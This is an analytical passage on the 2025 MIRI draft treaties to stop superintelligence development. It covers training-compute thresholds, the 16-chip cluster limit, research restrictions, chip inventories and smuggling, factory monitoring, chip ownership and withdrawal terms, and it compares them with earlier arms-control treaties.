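The November draft would require a country to report each training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for work such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations, and some of these runs could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

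Governments have set much higher limits, and crossing them only triggers duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for American policymakers, proposes a national license for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and another for data centers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, or roughly 100 H100s. A company could get a license under that plan for a run ten times the size that the 2025 drafts would ban.

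The highest training cap appears in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that Aguirre revised in 2025. It proposes an international agency that would agree on computing limits with member countries. Its example limits are 10²⁷ FLOP for training, a thousand times the cap in the 2025 drafts, and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model.

### What 16 chips can do

The 2025 drafts allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities, which cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. Chips count together toward this limit if they are in the same place, if their owner has networked them to work on the same task, or if the connections between their machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Three standard servers with eight H100s each in the same building would therefore need a declared facility.

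The number comes from the training limits. Developers increasingly train models with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but let an H100 work about twice as fast, at some 1,980 trillion operations per second. The November draft counts each of these operations in full, so the simpler format doesn't help anyone stay under a limit. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Assuming that they reach half their theoretical speed, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, a cluster of 16 performs:

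16 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.37 × 10²¹ FLOP per day

At that rate the cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in 731 days. Hobbyists are unlikely to cross the lower limit by accident, and anyone secretly training up to the banned level would have to keep the cluster running for two years, longer than any known training run.

The cluster limit does little to prevent further training of existing models. The owner of a lawful, unmonitored cluster of sixteen chips could download a powerful model and train it past the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. The authorities would have to rely on the legal ban and on informants to stop this.

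A violator could also spread one training run over several small clusters. Ten clusters of 16 chips could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. They wouldn't at present, because training requires chips to exchange large amounts of data, but researchers are working on methods that need less communication. Barnett's suggested responses include limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, lowering the permitted cluster size, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He warns that skilled operators might disguise their traffic and that lowering the permitted size would make the search for chips more intrusive.

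Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop from 16 to eight. They didn't start lower because small clusters are hard to find, and they expect even a limit of 16 to be difficult to enforce.

### Limits below today's models

An obvious objection is that the ban starts far below the compute used to train models that millions of people already use without disaster. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times the limit. A training run at the limit would cost only around a million dollars.

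The leading models of 2026 are much further above the limit. Companies often keep their training totals secret, but Barnett's chip counts allow a rough estimate. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or nearly 80 times the limit. With 100,000 chips, the total would be nearly 800 times the limit, and the newest chips are faster than H100s. Estimates from late 2025 already put the largest runs at around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost a thousand years.

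One reader of the November announcement thought the cluster limit was too strict, since the largest runs had not caused a catastrophe. The reader proposed allowing about 64 H100s, which would need some 50 years to match a frontier model even if methods became ten times as efficient. But at the threefold annual rate that MIRI uses, a tenfold gain takes only a little over two years. The proposal would work for 50 years only if governments stopped nearly all progress in methods.

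MIRI agrees that current models are not yet dangerous in the sense that matters for the treaty. It defends the lower limit because nobody knows how many FLOP it takes to train an ASI, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Developers can predict from small experiments how a measure of a model's prediction errors will fall as training grows, but nobody can reliably infer the model's real abilities from that measure. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, which they don't. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake hard.

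MIRI also imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years after it was published. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match one that had taken 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the compute used to train the DeepSeek and OpenAI models above. The limit would therefore be closer to the 2025 frontier than it looks, though still well below the 2026 frontier.

This is a good argument for a wide safety margin, but it doesn't show how wide the margin should be. MIRI calls 10²⁴ a gamble, since it might be enough for ASI, and accepts that a limit set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table." A drafter more worried about lost medical advances than about ASI could accept all of this reasoning and still choose 10²⁵. Someone worried about unemployment might set a lower limit than MIRI, because even small improvements on current models could eliminate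 jobs.

### How better methods erode the limits

Any fixed limit becomes weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If the treaty is to keep blocking the same models, the permitted cluster must shrink at the same rate:

permitted chips after *t* years = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ

The limit falls from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 1 after two and a half years. A single H100 is perhaps three to ten times as fast as a good gaming graphics card. One or two years later, inspectors would have to monitor gaming PCs in people's homes. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong to try.

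If the cluster limit stayed at 16, however, then after two years the cluster that once needed 731 days to train a forbidden model could train an equally capable one in 81 days.

The threefold figure may be too low. Barnett cites estimates of between 3 and 60 times a year, and MIRI thinks recent data show a much faster trend. At 60 times a year, work that now takes 16 chips would take only one in about eight months. The range is wide partly because it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data and larger runs.

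Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the FLOP required by a factor of about seven on its own. That is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A steady decline would give governments time to adjust the limits, but a jump like this could make the limits obsolete before anyone noticed.

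The treaty proposals deal with this in two ways. One is to keep lowering the limits. Miotti would have governments meet at least once a year in Geneva to review them, and the agency in *Keep the Future Human* could lower its cap to compensate for better algorithms. Under the November draft, the head of the technical staff could change the limits immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's governing council approved it. The other way is to slow algorithmic progress itself, which is the only way to preserve the limits once the clusters that matter are too small to find. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

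### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues describe restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no way around it. The two 2025 drafts differ in how much they would cover. The list in *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, part of the September draft, is very broad:

- any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that makes them more capable or more efficient;
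- training spread over many sites, or designed for consumer hardware;
- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

The first item covers the efficiency of using AI, so ways to run an existing chatbot with less computing power could fall under it. The November draft is narrower, restricting only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. It explicitly permits work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modeling. Other approaches to AI remain covered if they seem likely to lead to ASI. This leaves far more research unrestricted, but officials would have to judge where a discovery might lead. For example, a better training method for a medical model may also work for a general one.

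Chip research is on both lists because it affects how easily inspectors can find a cluster. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, so a hidden data center would draw less attention. New manufacturing methods could let someone make AI chips outside the few factories that inspectors would watch.

Both drafts divide restricted research into two classes, Controlled and Banned. Governments would have to monitor Controlled research and open it to the treaty's research division. They would prohibit Banned research, including funding, teaching or publishing it. The research division would set the boundary and revise it as the field changed. The November draft also ties the research rules to the training limits by allowing runs above 10²² FLOP to use only methods from an approved list, so a secret discovery would be of little use in a declared facility.

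Article IX covers enforcement. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with people working near the restricted areas of research, penalize violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. The United States and China would interview researchers, possibly with an official from the researcher's own country present, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The agencies would also track where former AI researchers went to work. As a precedent for this, Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

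The plan depends on how many researchers governments would have to track. Scher and colleagues counted about 2,700 people credited in the technical papers and announcements for six leading models, and estimated from this that the top companies employ some 5,000 AI researchers. Governments could probably keep track of that many, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

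The atomic planners of 1946 wanted the Atomic Development Authority to lead research, including research on explosives, so that its staff would recognize a new route to a bomb before a government could exploit it. Under the 2025 drafts, the technical staff would develop better ways to monitor chips, but no one, including the staff, would build more capable AI. Miotti's treaty was closer to the 1946 idea, since its future agency would study highly powerful AI to learn how to control it.

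For their research rules, Scher and colleagues turned instead to the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons and bomb material secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in a private company. Courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

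The November draft partly addresses the old worry that inspectors would fall behind the technology. The staff would see the code, data and results of permitted runs above 10²² FLOP, which Scher and colleagues expect to keep them somewhat up to date. They would learn little about a method developed in secret, because its inventor would be unlikely to submit it for approval.

AI that can do research would be even harder to police. Inspectors can use interviews and employment records to learn what people are working on, but a developer would need few people if a model could find better training methods by itself. Barnett therefore includes models that can automate AI research among those that governments must prevent anyone from training. Some companies are trying to build such models. According to MIRI, OpenAI has said it plans to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

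## Finding AI chips and moving them to declared sites

Before governments could enforce these limits, they would have to find the world's AI chips. Article V of the November draft would give each country 120 days from the start of the agreement to locate every covered chip cluster on its territory, make an inventory and move the chips to facilities declared to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical staff.

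Scher and colleagues reject the simpler plan of tracking only new chips. They argue that although new chips will soon outnumber the old ones, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary registration would be enough, since the United States and China would each assume the other was holding chips back.

### The procedure in Article V

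1. Each country moves its clusters into declared facilities. It may not hide chips or split up a cluster to get below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents.
2. Within the same 120 days, it gives the technical staff a register of its clusters. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where they have them, and the equipment that links them. The country updates it at least every 90 days.
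3. A country that wants to move AI chips, at home or abroad, gives at least 14 days' notice and waits for the technical staff to approve. Inspectors may watch the transfer. In an emergency the country can move the chips first and report as soon as practicable.
4. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the technical staff certify their destruction. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight or sell parts from them without permission.
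5. If a country has more sites than inspectors can monitor, the technical staff can make it merge them further.

Declared sites must also be easy for inspectors to reach. The draft suggests that each be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights.

The register would work much like the IAEA's material accounting, with an opening stock, additions and removals. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects that an inspector can count exactly, whereas some plutonium sticks to the pipes of the plants that process it. But an error in the opening stock would carry into every later update until someone found it, so the treaty depends heavily on getting that stock right in the first 120 days.

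### Which chips would move

Most of the world's AI chips could probably stay where they are. Under Scher and colleagues' plan, a data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would become a monitored facility once it had tamper-evident equipment and enough physical security. If the building couldn't be secured, its chips would have to move. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Clusters between these two sizes could presumably stay or move, depending on how easy their sites were to secure.

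Chips would be moved to declared sites because they don't yet have security features strong enough for inspectors to monitor them reliably from a distance. Scher and colleagues think the only other workable option today is to destroy them. They expect secure monitoring features to take another two to five years to develop, after which chips might not need to be in declared sites.

Consolidation also makes chips easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement. The drafters see this as an advantage, because a government that expects to lose its chips has less reason to cheat. A government that feared an unprovoked attack might see a risk in gathering valuable equipment in places its rivals knew about.

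### How many chips there are, and where

The world had AI chips equivalent to around 20 million H100s in May 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay by Josh You (2026) for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The total is now higher. Epoch AI's research collection *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of the processors it supplies to Google, equivalent to some 2 million H100s, or a tenth of the May total.

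Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the best-known AI developers, rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A government making an inventory of chips would therefore get most of its information from the cloud companies.

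The chips are also concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. If both countries declared everything, the United States would disclose about seven times as much as China. But American officials would have more reason to doubt the Chinese total, because smuggled chips make up an unknown part of it.

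Private researchers can already locate a large part of the world's AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the group's public database covered 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. One entry, *Huawei Horinger*, describes a data center in Inner Mongolia with the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. The researchers estimated its size from satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment, company statements and the supply of Huawei chips. The site has only 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

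These results support the view that big sites are easy to find, but most of the owners were not trying to hide them. Epoch AI finds data centers mainly through company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases, before it studies satellite images and building permits. Intelligence agencies have better tools, but under a treaty they would also have to look for sites that nobody had announced.

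### What governments could find

Scher and colleagues think data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Scher (2025) was no more confident about the smaller sites in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk he gave while the treaty was still being drafted. He said only that "maybe we can make it work."

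Even a very good inventory could miss a dangerous number of chips. If governments registered 99.9% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, they would miss 20,000. Gathered in one data center and running at the efficiency MIRI assumes, those chips could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 14 hours and exceed it roughly 150 times over in three months. MIRI considers a site that size findable, and the same chips scattered among hundreds of owners would be much less useful for training. The inventory therefore has to include every large site, though it can omit some scattered chips.

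Appendix D of the November draft separates two problems. A government has to find the clusters on its own territory, and other governments have to believe that it searched properly and declared what it found. The second problem is harder, because a foreign inspector can't rely on the local police. Scher and colleagues suggest several tools for one or both problems.

- Mandatory reporting would come first. Companies own most large clusters, and Scher expects them mostly to obey the law.
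- Sales records would serve as a check on the reports. Authorities would collect several years of records from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, and compare them with what buyers declared. Foreign inspectors might see only samples.
- Satellite images can reveal large data centers by their substations and transmission lines as well as their heat.
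- Power data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share it more readily. Inspectors would visit any site with unusually high consumption, including aluminum smelters and desalination plants, to confirm what it was doing.
- Interviews would cover the people who build and maintain data centers, down to the technicians who install the air conditioning.
- Whistleblowers would matter most for state projects, which employ many people even when they are secret. The drafters also expect more people to come forward in a world worried enough about AI to have signed the treaty.

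Satellites and power data are most useful for sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that, governments would rely mainly on paperwork, people and visits. For the smallest clusters, the drafters also propose paying owners who hand over their chips, running undercover police operations and monitoring the black market. Police would have to work within their own countries, because undercover operations across borders would raise serious questions of sovereignty. Foreign governments would therefore have the fewest independent checks on the clusters that are hardest to find.

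### What smuggling shows about tracking

American export controls have already tested how well a government can track chips after they are sold. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

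The researchers reached this figure in two ways. First, they added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to get about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely amount each one sold and got about 700,000. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The researchers allowed for anywhere from 10% to 80% of it being detected.

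Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers mentioned implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Scher and colleagues put the number smuggled into China at between 100,000 and 1 million.

Some of the cases came to light through comparisons that a chip register would make routine. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China. It also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such gaps show that something is wrong without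 revealing where the chips are.

Smuggling is weaker evidence against a treaty than it first appears. Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of these chips, so American officials had no help from Chinese police. If China joined the treaty, it would have to find the chips itself, and their owners could register them without admitting to a crime under Chinese law. But the evidence is more troubling if one suspects that the Chinese government itself wants to keep a hidden reserve. American sales records give the wrong destination for hundreds of thousands of chips, and on the middle estimate 1% of the smuggled total could reach the training limit in under two days. Foreign inspectors would then have to rely much more on intelligence and on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites.

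### Tracking new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Article VI of the November draft would have inspectors follow each AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared facility. Inspectors would also monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

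Scher suggests that inspectors could wait at those factories and record everything that leaves. Belfield (2024) studies possible institutions for governing AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He notes that the nuclear-related goods under international export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. He proposes starting with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity, then adding records of who holds each chip and random audits.

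The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a close model for factory monitoring. It let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of certain former missile factories for up to 13 years, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles large enough to carry a missile. An AI chip is much smaller than a missile and looks much like other chips from the outside. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could still recognize current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and the circuits that multiply matrices, though designs will change.

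The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and most governments don't recognize as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States. The drafters propose a similar arrangement for chips.

Article VI also governs trade. The technical staff would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to outsiders, which would give countries a reason to join. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would need the agreement of both the United States and China. The rule is stricter for equipment because a country that joined, built up a chip industry and then left could go on making chips, whereas chips it had bought would last only a few years. For the same reason, the two governments could cap the world's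 annual output of AI chips.

### Starting with the largest sites

Finding every cluster in 120 days may be impossible, and the November draft itself contains a slower timetable. Article V sets the deadline at 120 days for all clusters above the limit, but the plan in Appendix D allows two years for the smallest ones. The appendix seems more realistic. Its dates, together with MIRI's estimates of how fast each size of cluster could reach the limit for new models, are as follows:

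| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

The first day's work is only feasible if governments have prepared for it. Scher and colleagues want each country to know where its clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents are before the agreement takes effect, and to have trained staff and secure buildings ready. When it takes effect, domestic officials and foreign inspectors would go straight to the largest data centers to make sure nobody removed any chips. Most of these sites could keep serving customers while inspectors set up their equipment.

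Starting with the largest clusters makes sense because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. It would also bring most chips under monitoring quickly, since a small number of sites hold most of the world's stock. In every row of the table except the first, the target date falls at about the time a cluster of that size could complete a forbidden run. But a cluster slightly smaller than 100 might go unregistered for almost two years, and it could reach the limit in about four months. MIRI would presumably reply that a model trained right at the limit is unlikely to be dangerous yet.

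The main drawback of a gradual start is that it gives governments and owners more time to hide chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that earlier agreements also covered only what inspectors could check at the time. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. A shorter deadline would also do little good if nobody could meet it, and it might make honest countries look like violators.

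### Declarations in earlier treaties

Registers of dangerous equipment are common in arms control. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, the two governments used a classified agreement to exchange coordinates and diagrams of their weapons sites. They updated this data every six months, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The treaty also required unique identifiers on mobile missiles, similar to the serial numbers the chip register would use.

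Keeping track of weapons under START I was a much smaller task than registering AI chips would be. The treaty allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers, all held by the armed forces, and each government had spent decades counting the other's weapons by satellite. AI chips number in the millions and belong mostly to private companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, is a closer precedent in some respects because it covers private industry. It gives a new member 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, a quarter of the time Article V allows. According to Scher and colleagues, members have declared 97 production plants, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. A 1998 US law made American companies comply with the convention, and the drafters cite that law as a precedent for controls on private data centers.

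Some first declarations under the convention were incomplete. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding gaps, and the government repeatedly amended its declaration over the following decade. In Libya, the government that took power in 2011 reported chemical shells that Muammar Gaddafi's government had never declared. The Libyan case suggests that a stock can stay hidden through years of inspections until the government changes.

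Nuclear inspectors can sometimes detect a false declaration by analyzing the material itself. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, and only a small amount. Inspectors analyzed samples from the plant and concluded that it had done so more than once. A chip leaves no comparable trace of where it has been. Inspectors would have to find the chip, or a document or person that could lead them to it, so an incomplete chip inventory might be harder to correct than an incomplete nuclear one.

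### The cost to owners

The cost of moving chips would fall mainly on universities, start-ups and smaller companies, since the largest sites could stay in place. A cluster of 1,000 H100s cost about $30 million in mid-2025. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy such chips, or let owners keep them in monitored facilities with incentives such as cheap electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price to make sure nobody repairs them. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

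It is less clear what governments would owe the large companies. They would keep their chips but lose the right to use them for large training runs, and American courts don't always order compensation when a rule only limits what owners can do with their property. The sums at stake are enormous. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, much of it in the expectation of better models. Scher contrasts Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025 with the roughly $10 billion market for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned to protect the ozone layer. Comparing a company's value with the size of a market exaggerates the difference, but the AI industry is clearly much larger than any that an arms control treaty has restricted.

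### China's own chips

If China could make large numbers of AI chips itself, monitoring a few factories in Taiwan would no longer be enough. So far, China's output is small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese producer, to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

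Huawei's small share matters for the race between the two countries, but the treaty depends on the absolute number of chips. The Horinger data center alone could reach the training limit in about three and a half hours at the efficiency MIRI assumes. American inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories as well as data centers, and would have to compare Huawei's production records with the chips they found. They couldn't check those records against an American or Taiwanese supplier's records, the way they could for Nvidia chips.

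China might also object to the rules for chipmaking equipment. American export controls are one reason Huawei is so far behind, and under Article VI the United States could keep blocking sales of the machines that would help Huawei catch up. China could block sales to the United States too, but it has much less to withhold. A Chinese negotiator might accept limits on training that applied equally to both countries but refuse a treaty that made China's disadvantage in chipmaking permanent.

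## Deciding who owns and who holds the chips

A treaty that puts chips in declared sites must also settle who controls them. Control can be split, so one party may hold legal title to the chips, another may have the keys to the building, and a third may run the machines or be able to switch them off.

Nuclear history has examples of such divided control. From 1959 to 1963, British crews operated 60 Thor missiles with American warheads, and launching one required a key from a British officer and another from an American officer. Since 2019, the IAEA has owned a reserve of about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their usual supply, but a Kazakh company stores it at its own plant in Kazakhstan.

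The table applies the three kinds of control to chips and compares them with the November draft. The Executive Council is that draft's governing body, and its first members would be the United States and China.

| | Ownership | Custody | Safeguards | November draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has title? | International body | Present owners | Present owners | Present owners, including companies |
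| Who has the keys? | International body | International or joint body | Owner | Owner, who needs permission to move chips |
| Who runs the machines? | International staff | Owner, usually from a distance | Owner | Owner |
| Who can switch them off? | International body | Custodian | Owner or its government | Owner; the technical staff can order a shutdown, and the Executive Council may get a remote switch |
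| What counts as a violation? | Any large cluster outside the body's control | Taking chips or locking out the custodian | Undeclared chips, false records or forbidden use | As under safeguards, plus moving chips without permission |

### Private ownership in the 2025 drafts

Neither 2025 draft would require an international body to buy or take over the world's chips. According to the September notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, gathering chips in monitored sites "does not require that governments take ownership of chips." Scher and colleagues repeat this in the November draft. A large data center could remain privately owned and continue permitted work, such as running old models.

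Small owners would still legally own their chips but would have less control over them, because the chips would sit in someone else's building and the owners would need the operator's help to get them back. The operator would have a form of custody, though it might be an ordinary data center company rather than an international body.

Large owners would also face stricter rules than nuclear safeguards impose. A country must tell the IAEA before it exports a large amount of safeguarded nuclear material, but the agency cannot forbid the export. The treaty's technical staff, by contrast, could block any planned transfer of chips. They could also make a country merge its data centers, a power the IAEA does not have over nuclear plants. If the Executive Council found that a country had violated the treaty, it could require that country to give up AI hardware, so a company might lose its chips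 because of something its government did.

Article I of the November draft would also allow only parties to the agreement to "own or operate" chips that might lead to ASI without supervision. People in other countries could still rent monitored computing time in a member country, although Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too if necessary.

The November draft therefore combines safeguards with some of a custodian's powers. A company would own and run its chips but could not freely move, sell or scrap them.

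Denying chips to outsiders would work only if the suppliers kept to the rule. In 1992 the main nuclear suppliers agreed that, except for the five recognized nuclear powers, they would make major sales only to countries with IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which had tested bombs and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A large market outside the chip coalition could put similar pressure on chipmakers and their governments to make exceptions.

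### What a withdrawing country would give up

Under both drafts, a country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year it would have to send all its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad or permanently disable them. The September draft's *Article XV*, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, would put whatever left the country under control approved by the new international agency. In the November draft, the Executive Council would give the approval. Neither draft requires an international body to hold the chips itself, so they might go to a data center in a third country.

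Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. For example, *Article XVI* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention website lets a country leave that convention on 90 days' notice if it explains why, without having to hand over any equipment.

Experts have suggested similar terms for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea withdrew, proposed that a country leaving after a violation should have to surrender nuclear material and equipment it received as a member. Governments have not acted on such ideas. Ford writes in the *Fletcher Forum*, a foreign policy journal, that the withdrawal issue "has languished" despite such proposals.

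A government that wanted to build ASI would have little reason to give notice under Article XV, because it could start training and a large site can pass the training limit within hours. The clause is more likely to restrain a government that wants to leave for another reason, such as the cost of the treaty, because it would also lose its chips. A country that kept them would face Protective Actions, the drafts' term for measures, up to military force, that members may take against forbidden AI development. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not make North Korea give up its weapons.

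The clause would also be much weaker against the two countries that matter most. The Executive Council decides by consensus, and the November draft does not suspend a member that has given notice of withdrawal. If the United States withdrew, it could therefore block every proposed destination for its chips. The only other option, disabling them, would require American cooperation.

Article XV does not provide compensation for private owners. U.S. cloud companies would therefore have a strong reason to oppose withdrawal once the United States had joined, but the risk of going uncompensated would also give them a reason to oppose joining.

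### The precedents that the drafters cite

The drafters rely heavily on earlier treaties to show that their plan is practical. The preamble of the September draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website cites "prior arms control and nonproliferation agreements", and the November draft discusses precedents for each article. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the model for the preamble and Article I. The rules on challenge inspections and disputes come mainly from the Chemical Weapons Convention, while START I provides examples of declarations, inspections and limits on where weapons may be located. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, countries exchanged inventories of their warships and scrapped ships the treaty named.

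Under all four treaties, owners kept their equipment until it was destroyed. The American precedents for monitoring data centers also involve private businesses. Scher and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and that American meat producers can slaughter animals only when federal inspectors are on site.

The November draft does not mention the Baruch Plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report or the Atomic Development Authority. Its only precedent from 1946 is the American Atomic Energy Act. Besides setting secrecy rules, that act made the federal government the sole owner of bomb material in the United States and of the plants that could make it in quantity. Congress let companies own power reactors from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964. Under either 2025 draft, a government could nationalize its AI chips, as the 1946 act did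 with bomb material, provided it still admitted the inspectors.

The drafters do not explain why they left out the 1946 plan, but one possible reason is that it never took effect. Scher and colleagues value precedents as evidence that governments can put a measure into practice, which a failed proposal cannot provide. In his talk, Scher also said he wanted the analogies to show only that governments had done similar things before, and he warned against treating them as proof that such a treaty would be normal.

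Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which is trying to win over about a dozen people who might persuade President Trump to seek an AI treaty with China. He points out that the United States presented the original Baruch Plan on the day Trump was born.

### Controlling owners through the supply of new chips

Belfield would also leave chips with their owners, but his Secure Chips Agreement relies on their need for new ones. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that complied with safeguards set by an international AI agency. Similarly, the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members supply nuclear material and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. A country that broke the chip rules would keep the chips it had already bought, but they would be out of date within a few years.

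The agreement needs the active support of only a few suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Its chip registry could start with reports from six companies. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. His purpose also differs from MIRI's, because he wants frontier training to continue under supervision.

Later versions of the agreement would add controls inside the chips. One type, which Belfield calls remote enforcement, would slow or stop a chip unless an outside party regularly renewed its digital certificate. Another type would block a large training run until several parties had approved it. The parties that issued these approvals would have much of a custodian's power without guarding the building, so the agreement would begin as safeguards and move toward custody.

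Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. China might see it as hostile, although he points out that it would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips. Threatening to withhold chips would affect the United States least, because it has most of the existing chips and designs most of the new ones.

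### An international operator

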